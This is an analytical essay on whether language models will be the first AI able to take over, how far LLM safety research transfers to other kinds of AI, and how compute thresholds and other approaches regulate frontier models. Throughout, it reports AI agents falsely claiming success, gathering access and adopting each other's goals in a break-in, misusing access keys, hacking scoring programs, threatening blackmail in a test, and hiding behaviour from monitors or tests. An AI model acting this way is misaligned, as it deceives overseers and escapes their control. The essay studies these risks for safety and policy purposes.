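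Alpöge worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics, and that he says Claude often "outpaced" him. A language model therefore did much of the work of solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, although a person chose the problem and the general approach.

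Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, might come in 2050.

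Ruthenis's forecast has clearly failed for mathematics, unless one puts a lot of weight on its words about inventing whole new fields. It is too early to say whether the models have invented one. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the new proof used completely different ideas. Alpöge does not yet understand all of the new proof himself.

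The failure of the forecast also weakens the reassurance that went with it. If language models were safe only because they could not make great discoveries, then models that make them may no longer be safe. The agents that gathered access for a group during the Hugging Face break-in were also language models. Alternatively, skill at science may not determine how dangerous a model is, since a model can be brilliant at proofs and bad at secret plans. In that case, a model's limits at science were never a good reason to think it safe. Either way, the claim that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without any danger of takeover now has little support.

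Byrnes's argument holds up better, because he did not say that language models would fail at mathematics. He used the Riemann hypothesis only as an example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a large reward. His standard is whether AI can carry out large projects by itself, and agents still need people to direct and correct them on long ones. Mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, one person found what generations of others had missed, which also fits Byrnes's argument.

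His claim that imitation leaves language models with a natural ceiling looks weaker, though. Developers can reward a model whenever a computer verifies its proof, so the model can learn from successes that no human has had. This training may not help much where no program can check the answer. Understanding AI suggests that we could end up with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Running a company for years and taking over the world are both more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem, because other people react to what one does.

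Byrnes also expects language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI only as ordinary research tools do, like a search engine or a library of code. That is now hard to believe, because a model that supplies arguments beyond an expert's own command of the subject is contributing ideas, and such a model might do well at the mathematics of learning algorithms. Language models could therefore discover the algorithm that replaces them. Byrnes considered this possibility and said he might not care, since the danger he worries about begins after the discovery. But it would affect how much time people have. If AI can search for new algorithms faster than human researchers can, when brain-like AGI arrives depends partly on how good language models become.

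### What researchers expect

AI safety specialists are much more confident than AI researchers in general that language models will lead to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses, from his impression of the field rather than a survey, that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them would say, if asked directly, that the technology might change in important ways.

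In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not necessarily contradict the LLM-first view, because the question was about scaling, and developers have also changed how they train the models, for example by using much more reinforcement learning. Someone who thought that larger models would not be enough could still expect AGI to come from a language model with several new ideas added. The survey is evidence that experts expected something to be missing, but weaker evidence about what it was. The respondents also answered before the results of 2026, which surprised both professional mathematicians and experienced forecasters.

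People who disagree on this question also expect different timelines. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that the next paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, and he was sceptical that it would take less than five, so even he expects language models to have little competition until about 2030. The AI Futures Project expects language models to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, an LLM will be the first AI that could become dangerous, and brain-like AGI will come later or as a result of the LLM's work.

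An AI system would not have to be superintelligent to take over. Language models with every weakness that Byrnes and LeCun describe could still do it if millions of copies worked together and people had already connected them to most of the economy. Byrnes himself does not want to discourage anyone from preparing in case he is wrong about language models.

If an AI becomes able to take over in the next few years, it will most likely be a language model or a system built around one, because no other kind of AI is close to having the necessary range of abilities. This conclusion becomes weaker for later dates. For the 2040s, the evidence still favours some form of machine learning, but it gives little reason to expect that the system will have begun by learning to predict human text.

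## Does work on language models help if the dangerous AI is of another kind?

Even if the first AI able to take over is not a language model, some safety research on language models could still be useful. Transfer is the degree to which safety work on one kind of AI remains useful for another. It is direct when researchers apply the same methods to the new system, and indirect when language models help people build or supervise that system.

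How much of the work on LLMs transfers depends on how different the new system is. It might be similar to an LLM, such as a model that gains most of its abilities by adding to a store of memories. It might instead be a hybrid that relies heavily on explicit symbols and rules, or a system that learns to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. People who argue that the work transfers usually assume that the system is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do particular things.

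Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the inventions behind LLMs as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer (the network design that LLMs use) from 2017 and written-out reasoning from 2024. The essay argues that a future AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. If so, a safety method that works on any trained neural network would probably still work under a new paradigm, but one that depends on a model writing out its reasoning might not.

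### Tests, tools and experiments

Behavioural tests transfer most easily to other kinds of AI, because a tester only has to set a task and see what the system does. Researchers can test any AI that can attempt the task to see whether it will help to make a weapon, or whether it behaves worse when it seems to be unobserved. They could also reuse the software that runs the tests, including Petri, an automated agent that probes models for bad behaviour.

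Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems more closely tied to one design. In one common method, researchers break a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and work out what each one represents from the inputs that activate it. This could still work on other kinds of AI, since no general system needs everything it knows for any single task. Different systems that learn about the same world may also come to represent it in similar ways. Researchers have translated between the internal representations of different models without any matched examples. If such translation works for a new kind of AI, an LLM might help them turn its internal activity into English.

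Experimental designs can transfer to another kind of AI even when results do not. In one design, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and then see which methods can uncover it. In another, they train a model on tasks with loopholes and check whether learning to cheat makes it more dangerous elsewhere, as it did in Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers would have to rerun these experiments on the new system, but LLM agents could do much of the programming.

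Having the designs ready would matter most if a new kind of AI became superhuman as quickly as Steven Byrnes expects. Byrnes wants researchers to work out procedures for testing such an AI in a sandbox before it seems relevant to anything. They could do much of that preparation on LLMs. He also sees a problem with relying on tests, because a brain-like AI would keep learning and might later work out something it didn't understand during a test. Testers could reuse their tests on such a system, but they would have to keep repeating them.

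### Language models as builders and guards

LLM agents already do a large share of the work at leading AI companies, so they will probably help to develop whatever replaces them. A badly misaligned LLM could sabotage research on the safety of its successor, or shape the successor to serve its own aims. It seems more likely that an LLM would do the safety work poorly and wrongly report that its successor was safe, since agents in 2026 often took shortcuts and sometimes reported success they had not achieved. Such a false report could do great harm even if the LLM had no secret plan. Training LLMs to try hard on problems whose answers are hard to check, and to admit when they have failed, would reduce that danger whatever kind of AI the successor is.

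LLMs could also watch over a new kind of AI and block suspicious actions, in which case research on LLM monitors would be directly useful. For example, Anthropic's monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's misconduct when it saw the model's actions without its excuses. The same might well be true for a monitor of any agent that can explain itself.

Byrnes is pessimistic about getting AI to do alignment research. He argues that an unaligned AI would at best try to impress people, who are sometimes impressed by alignment ideas that are wrong. He adds that a brain-like AI good enough to help would find inventing superintelligence much easier than solving alignment, because superintelligence would need only a little more of the same work, while alignment needs new concepts. He welcomes help from LLMs but expects little from it.

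But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, reliable LLMs are more valuable, because they would be the only AI able to help in time.

### What may not carry over

Research on chain of thought is the clearest case of work that might not transfer, since another kind of AI may not reason in words. The research may not stay useful even for LLMs. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

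A less obvious problem is that two kinds of AI might learn different things from the same training. A questionnaire that reliably identifies LLMs that flatter their users might not predict flattery in another kind of AI. Researchers also worry that misbehaviour they deliberately train into an LLM differs from misbehaviour that arises on its own, and the difference could be greater in an unfamiliar system.

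In 2025 Anthropic found that steps to reduce reward hacking also reduced deception and sabotage. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who took this as a serious sign that alignment is solvable. The essay is more cautious, because progress on LLMs does not guarantee progress on AI in general. The result may arise because LLMs have learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to behave badly in other ways. If so, reducing reward hacking in an AI that never learned from human writing might not reduce deception or sabotage.

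Thane Ruthenis made a stronger version of this objection in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. The older arguments about AI risk concern powerful agents that model the world and act to get what they want, while the newer, more optimistic ones concern whatever current training methods produce. Ruthenis thinks people often tacitly assume that these are the same systems, although that is a strong claim about how minds work, with little evidence behind it. This is a good reason not to treat an LLM's good behaviour as evidence about a very different machine, but a much weaker reason to throw away the tests, because researchers would use them to find out whether the new machine behaves differently.

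Work on LLMs could also make matters worse. A more reliable model is more useful to everyone, including people trying to invent a more dangerous kind of AI. Safety research that made LLMs better research assistants might therefore help them build it sooner.

### Transistors and computers

Some critics doubt that findings about particular LLMs will matter even if LLMs remain important. They expect any system that causes a disaster to combine many models with other software, which can check answers, provide backups and restrict components that people don't trust. They compare today's research to trying to prevent future cyberattacks in the 1960s by studying transistors. Researchers could have shown that transistors fail in extreme conditions, but engineers later solved nearly all such problems in the transistors themselves or with simple error correction, and hackers attack computers in other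 ways.

The usual reply is that the worst dangers are likely to come from the parts of an AI system that nobody understands. People can read the code that connects the components, but they cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way. An LLM inside a larger system may also pursue an aim, which a transistor cannot do. Much research on LLMs would probably also apply to other deep neural networks, since developers train them by similar methods.

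*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* describes a recent cyber-espionage campaign that both sides can cite. The attackers divided the campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks. They hid the purpose of these tasks from Claude by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security company, and Claude carried them out. Making each copy of a model well-behaved does not solve this problem. The essay suggests that whatever coordinates such tasks may need to see the whole plan, in which case a well-aligned coordinator might refuse. But the attackers could coordinate the tasks themselves or use a model that would not refuse.

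In the Hugging Face break-in, agents adopted one another's goals through a message board, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. The critics are therefore right that studying models one at a time is not enough. Researchers also need to study groups of agents and the software around them, and they can do much of that with the models they already have.

### Would companies do this work anyway?

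Another criticism accepts that the research is useful but denies that it should count as work against catastrophe. Someone who worries about superintelligence decides to work on alignment, then on aligning current models, and ends up testing and monitoring a commercial product. Companies need this work to sell the product, so they have a reason to pay for it. If charities worried about future rogue vehicles paid people to make today's self-driving cars safer, the cars would improve and more people would use them. In AI, wider use brings in money for the next, more powerful model.

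In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Product testing qualifies under this definition, but they argue that the definition conflicts with how people in the field often talk. Whether or not product testing counts as AI safety, a charity or government still has to decide whether to pay for work that a company might do anyway.

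Some safety work on language models can probably be left to companies, which have good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers or losing their files. They have weaker reasons to fix faults that customers rarely see, and safety can conflict with usefulness. Commercial incentives did not lead Anthropic to use the exercises that would have reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning, or OpenAI to test its agents with the protections that customers get.

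The same critics say that experiments on LLMs are often poor evidence about superintelligence. They argue that a strong reasoner will reason through any story researchers give it, so a model writing about deceiving people doesn't prove that future AI will be deceptive, any more than a model writing about oneness with the universe proves that future AI will be spiritual. This is a fair warning about tests such as the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail, but it applies much less to agents that misused other people's access keys during ordinary work.

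### A worked example

How much transfer is needed to justify starting with LLMs? Let p be the chance that the first AI able to take over is an LLM. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if it is an LLM, and b the chance if it is something else. Then

total risk = pa + (1 − p)b

These numbers are invented for illustration. If p is 0.7, a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the total risk is 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29.

Suppose a research programme on either kind of AI would cut the danger from that kind by a tenth. If none of the benefit transfers to the other kind, work on LLMs removes a tenth of 0.14, which is 0.014. Work on the other kind removes slightly more, a tenth of 0.15, which is 0.015.

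Let t be the fraction of the benefit from LLM work that carries over to the other kind of AI. If t is 0.3, LLM work also cuts the danger from the other kind by 3%, which removes another 0.0045. That brings the total to 0.0185, so LLM work comes first. The two programmes tie when t is about 0.07.

So little transfer is enough because these values of p, a and b make the two programmes almost equal to begin with. Other values of p give very different results:

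| Chance that the first AI able to take over is an LLM (p) | Risk removed by LLM work without transfer | Risk removed by work on the other kind | Transfer at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.005 | None needed |

Someone who thinks the danger is equally likely to come from either kind of AI therefore needs to believe that more than half the benefit carries over, while someone who is nearly certain it will come from an LLM can ignore how much carries over.

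The assumption that both programmes cut their own risk by a tenth may matter even more. Nobody can run experiments on an AI that doesn't exist, so work on it might achieve only half as much. It would then remove 0.0075 when p is 0.7, and LLM work would reduce risk more even without any transfer. But most safety researchers already concentrate on LLMs, so one more person might make a bigger difference by studying something few others study. Byrnes, for example, studies the brain for clues about how to control an AI that works like it.

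Transfer can also be negative. If LLM work made the other kind of AI arrive sooner and therefore 3% more dangerous, the work would reduce risk by only 0.014 − 0.0045 = 0.0095, much less than direct work on the other kind would.

### Are language models the safer kind of AI?

The example assumes that another kind of AI would be more dangerous than an LLM, and several writers agree. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that LLMs could talk, and had absorbed a great deal about human values, long before they were capable of taking over. Developers can ask a model during training whether the process is giving it bad habits. They can also show it examples of good behaviour and rely on it to grasp the general idea, instead of defining goodness mathematically. The best LLMs also need so much computing power that few groups can build them.

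The tech investor Jaan Tallinn agreed about computing power in a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. But he thought the overall trend in AI had been bad, because developers had moved from programs whose rules people wrote down to networks that nobody understands. One reply to *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* makes the same complaint, and another warns that companies moving very fast could fail even if alignment is easy.

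In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that it is easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's LLMs because they imitate people. He expects future AI to rely on reinforcement learning instead, and to treat people as one more resource to exploit. His view makes b much larger than a, but it also suggests that t is small. If LLMs behave well because they imitate people, methods that build on this imitation will not work on a machine that learned some other way.

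*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), gives the most detailed argument for favouring systems built on LLMs. A "language agent" combines an LLM with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the neighbours for votes.

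Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid three familiar problems. One is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, so it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, developers can give the instruction in English instead.

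An AI may also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. One AI trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. An LLM, however, understands that spare keys are useless once the chests are open. People can also read a language agent's plans, but they often cannot tell why other neural networks act as they do.

To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from Joe Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps to a catastrophe. The steps are roughly that safe systems are hard to build (0.4), that some systems seek power (0.65), that people fail to stop them (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents made the first and third steps much less likely and the second somewhat less likely. Taking "much less" to mean a tenth as likely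 and "somewhat less" to mean half as likely, they got a risk of 0.05%. Cutting the probabilities by a half and a quarter instead, they got 1.9%. The estimated risk therefore falls either about 200-fold or about fivefold, depending on the numbers they assign to two vague phrases.

Later developments have weakened the argument. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train the LLMs inside agents, so badly chosen rewards can still produce bad aims. Agents that hack a scoring program usually do so despite clear instructions in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought an LLM could hardly promote its own goals through an agent, because nobody would tell it that its outputs controlled one, but developers now train models specifically to act as agents.

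Their point about readable plans has held up better, since routine monitoring could have caught every incident on METR's list. This advantage will shrink if models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Goldstein has since moderated his position, and says in the essay he co-wrote for AI Frontiers that LLMs pose risks of their own.

Easier alignment may also help criminals. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that language agents would probably do more harm than good because malicious people could control them more easily. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum compares the good and bad uses of AI in general, many of which, such as cancer detection and surveillance, would come about even if nobody solved alignment. He argues that Yum should instead compare a world with the alignment method to one without it, and include the catastrophe that alignment is meant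 to prevent. This is a good answer to the claim that alignment is harmful overall, but it does not show that the gain outweighs the extra misuse, which depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

### Should safety-minded people speed up language models?

If LLMs are the safer kind of AI, it might be good for them to become superintelligent first. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* reaches this conclusion by the same sort of arithmetic. In its example, a genius who can make any one thing a tenth more or less likely could reduce risk more by making LLMs more capable than by making them safer.

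The invented numbers in the worked example give the same ranking. Raising p by a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.77, cuts the total risk by 0.021, from 0.29 to 0.269, which is a larger cut than any of the research programmes made.

According to the essay, readers shouldn't take its numbers seriously, because some things are much harder to change than others. Companies already spend enormous sums on making LLMs more capable, so one more researcher would hardly affect p. That person might achieve far more in safety, where fewer people work.

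A more serious objection is that the calculation keeps *a* fixed, but faster progress on LLMs leaves less time to make them safe. In the example, a rise in *a* from 0.2 to just under 0.23 would cancel the whole benefit. Given the competition between AI companies, a rise of that size is easy to imagine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not recommend making agents more capable either. They say only that people who are going to invest in agents should choose language agents over those trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

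Slowing down the alternatives would raise p without this drawback. Byrnes would like the search for brain-like AI to fail for as long as possible, but he thinks governments have little chance of stopping researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help those researchers, who can say they dislike LLMs too and present their own work as the safe alternative.

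Even if LLMs came first, the danger from other kinds of AI would remain. Tallinn noted that once LLMs start developing AI, the systems they develop "might no longer be LLMs". The formula covers only the first AI able to take over, so a safe LLM counts as a success even if its owners then use it to build something much more dangerous. A safe LLM would protect people for long only if it helped them make the next system safe or agree not to build it.

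## Is the model the right thing to regulate?

Choosing the wrong target wastes effort in research, but in law it also burdens harmless people and misses dangerous ones. The main laws on catastrophic AI risk single out individual models by how much computation developers used to train them. That was reasonable in 2023, when the strongest models also took the most computation to train, but it looks much less reasonable given figures that Anthropic published in December 2026.

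### How the law singles out strong models

The European Union's AI Act, as proposed in 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It placed strict duties on AI for hiring or policing, for example, and few or none on most other software. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating. The same program could write a poem or rank job applicants, which did not fit a list of uses, so lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models.

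Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The Act requires the developer to document how it made the model, inform companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

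The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm across the EU. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Martino Lena complains that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose these decisions.

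California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

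New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California's law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law aimed at the largest models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. State legislators then moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but most still focused on large models.

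### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure those until the model exists, and even then the tests are disputed. Before a training run starts, the company knows roughly how many operations it will take. That number is also fairly easy to check, since a very large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

Computation has also tracked ability quite well, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such runs.

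Supporters mostly see the threshold as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A threshold meant to prevent catastrophe should err on the low side, because a dangerous model below it may get no official scrutiny, whereas the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some testing and paperwork.

### Which thresholds would a Claude model cross?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models set new records for ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

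Suppose one such model took 5 × 10^25 operations and a smaller one took 5 × 10^24. These figures are invented because Anthropic has not published a number for each model.

| Threshold | Model at 5 × 10^25 | Model at 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10^23) | 500 times the threshold | 50 times the threshold |
| EU, presumed systemic risk (10^25) | 5 times the threshold | Half the threshold |
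| California and New York, frontier model (10^26) | Half the threshold | A twentieth of the threshold |

The larger model would have to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, but it would not count as a frontier model in California. The smaller model would have only the EU's basic duties. GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, falls on the same side of every threshold as the larger model. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

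Anthropic's statement says only "most", so it is consistent with Fable and Mythos, its strongest models, having used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under Californian law and must publish its safety plan. But the law requires reports only on frontier models, so it would not require one on a smaller Claude model. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. Other companies keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem is.

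The thresholds will probably miss more models as algorithms improve. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the 10^26 threshold in July 2023, 41 months before Kaplan's disclosure. At that rate, the requirement would have halved about five times, and reaching a standard that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would now take about 3 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

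Companies have also found ways to improve models without a bigger pre-training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than its predecessor, whereas each earlier model in the series had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. The change was partly temporary, because OpenAI lacked the chips to continue the trend.

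Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 since June, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish. It had treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold cut offsets only about 27 months of progress.

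### Would another number work better?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Unlike a count of operations, this would account for better algorithms, but pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

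OpenAI's own data show the same problem over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, though almost three years separated them. Companies also calculate loss on different data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat when the rewards are faulty.

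Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and on how much AI contributes to building new AI. These checks measure the danger more directly, but carrying them out and interpreting them is harder than comparing one number with another, especially when models may detect that they are being tested.

The EU has a sensible compromise. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. The threshold still gives regulators an early alert, and they can act on a remarkable model below it without waiting for new legislation. California's law has no such discretion for individual models, although a state department must review the definitions every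 year from 2027.

### Regulating uses instead

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued against regulating models at all in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. He sees a trained model as a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If the law demanded that guarantee, he argued, developers could comply only by keeping the full model from the public. A few companies and governments would then have the most powerful technology in the world, while everyone else got a restricted version or nothing.

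Howard would regulate high-risk applications. This approach suits most uses of AI. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous misdiagnosis looks like and can hold a hospital responsible for one, whichever model the hospital bought. Nobody has to predict which abilities will emerge from a training run.

The approach is much weaker against catastrophe. Mass murder is already illegal, and a ban on using a chatbot to start a pandemic will not deter a terrorist willing to cause one. Punishment afterwards would help little. Rules on uses also apply too late to prevent accidents inside AI companies, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Howard's warning about concentrated power is still a good reason to keep rules on models light where the danger is speculative.

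### Regulating agents that plan

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors chose a different target for regulation, "long-term planning agents". These systems prefer one plan to another because they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. An agent trained to maximise rewards might secure them by taking control of whatever supplies them and preventing people from interfering.

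Cohen and colleagues argued that tests cannot solve this problem. A sufficiently capable agent might notice that it was being tested and behave well until it had a real chance to take control. Giving it that chance to see how it behaves would be dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

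This proposal covers a planning agent however it is built. If Steven Byrnes is right that the danger will come from brain-like AI, a law on long-term planning would cover it even if a law on language models did not. The worry about tests has also held up over time.

The boundary is hard to draw. In early 2024 it was still possible to distinguish a chatbot, which mostly imitated text, from an agent trained to pursue goals, but developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks that take hours. A strict definition of "long-term" might leave out every existing model, and a loose one might ban most of the industry's best products. To enforce the law, a government would also have to control resources such as computing power and large trained models, so the law would still have to regulate computation.

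A milder proposal in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns agents that already exist. It would ask a federal standards institute to write guidelines on tracking agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The guidelines would help organisations that use ordinary agents, but would do little about a developer's secret project or people who ignore guidelines.

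### When the danger lies in a larger system

Baum suggests that LLMs contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of larger systems. If so, rules on single models may miss the danger. For example, a program for controlling a power station might connect an LLM to separate planning software, sensors and machinery, and each part might look harmless on its own.

Counting training operations cannot detect the abilities a system gains from connecting models. Suppose a company connects two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, so that one plans and the other carries out the plans. Together they took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but each is still below California's threshold of 10^26. Good scaffolding can also add a lot of ability without any training.

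Regulators could require developers to test a model with the best tools and scaffolding available, both alone and alongside other models. This would catch some dangerous combinations, but a developer cannot test everything that customers will later build. Regulators could instead regulate whoever assembles the final system, which is where the danger arises. But this gives up a major advantage of regulating models, because only a few companies can train the strongest models, while millions of people can connect one to other software. Regulating system builders is therefore most practical where there are already inspectors and few operators, as in power grids and the armed forces.

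### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes that duties should depend on the developer as a whole. A large company would qualify if, for example, it spent enough on AI research each year, even if no single model crossed a threshold. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks overall, because a bank can fail even if every individual loan looked acceptable.

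Regulating the company fits the incidents of 2026 better than regulating individual models, because faulty rewards, badly sealed test environments and ignored warnings are problems with how a company works. An inspector with access to the whole company could examine models it never sells and the research that AI does for it. Anthropic would also still be covered if its next model needed only a tenth as much computation.

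But a company's size is also only a stand-in for danger. A small team that found Byrnes's simple algorithm might have no revenue and a modest budget. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, required more than $50 million in revenue even for the basic category of "frontier developer", according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would not have been covered.

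The bill's strictest duties applied to companies that had at least $500 million in revenue and had trained a frontier model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies this would cover. California's law also bases its strictest duties on both size and computation. Requiring both spares rich companies that train no frontier models and small companies that do, but it also lets a very large developer avoid those duties by keeping every model below 10^26 operations. If lawmakers want to regulate the company, its spending on AI research is a better measure than its revenue or its largest training run.

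### Strengthening society's defences

Governments can also make attacks less likely to succeed without regulating developers, for example through checks on DNA orders. Early detection of new diseases and stocks of protective equipment would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

Testing models and strengthening defences can support each other, as a current example from computer security shows. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in cryptography, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An upgrade protects people from any attacker who finds the same weaknesses, and in this case the defenders learned where to look from the companies that built the models.

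However, defences take time to put in place, and each protects against only some threats. A vaccine does not protect a power station, and replacing cryptography across the world's banks, phones and government offices takes years. There is also no obvious defence against an AI takeover. Better computer security would make it harder for an AI system to escape or seize machines, but it would not help much if people had willingly given the system control. Defences therefore work much better against misuse than against misalignment.

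### What happens when anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and alter them on their own computers. The developer can then no longer monitor use, refuse a suspicious customer or switch the model off, so rules on the model have to reduce the risk before release. The EU excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

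The EU's guidelines also treat anyone who retrains a model as its new provider if the retraining uses more than about a third of the original computation. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests takes far less. Somebody retraining a model that was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would take on a provider's duties only after using about 2 × 10^25, as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

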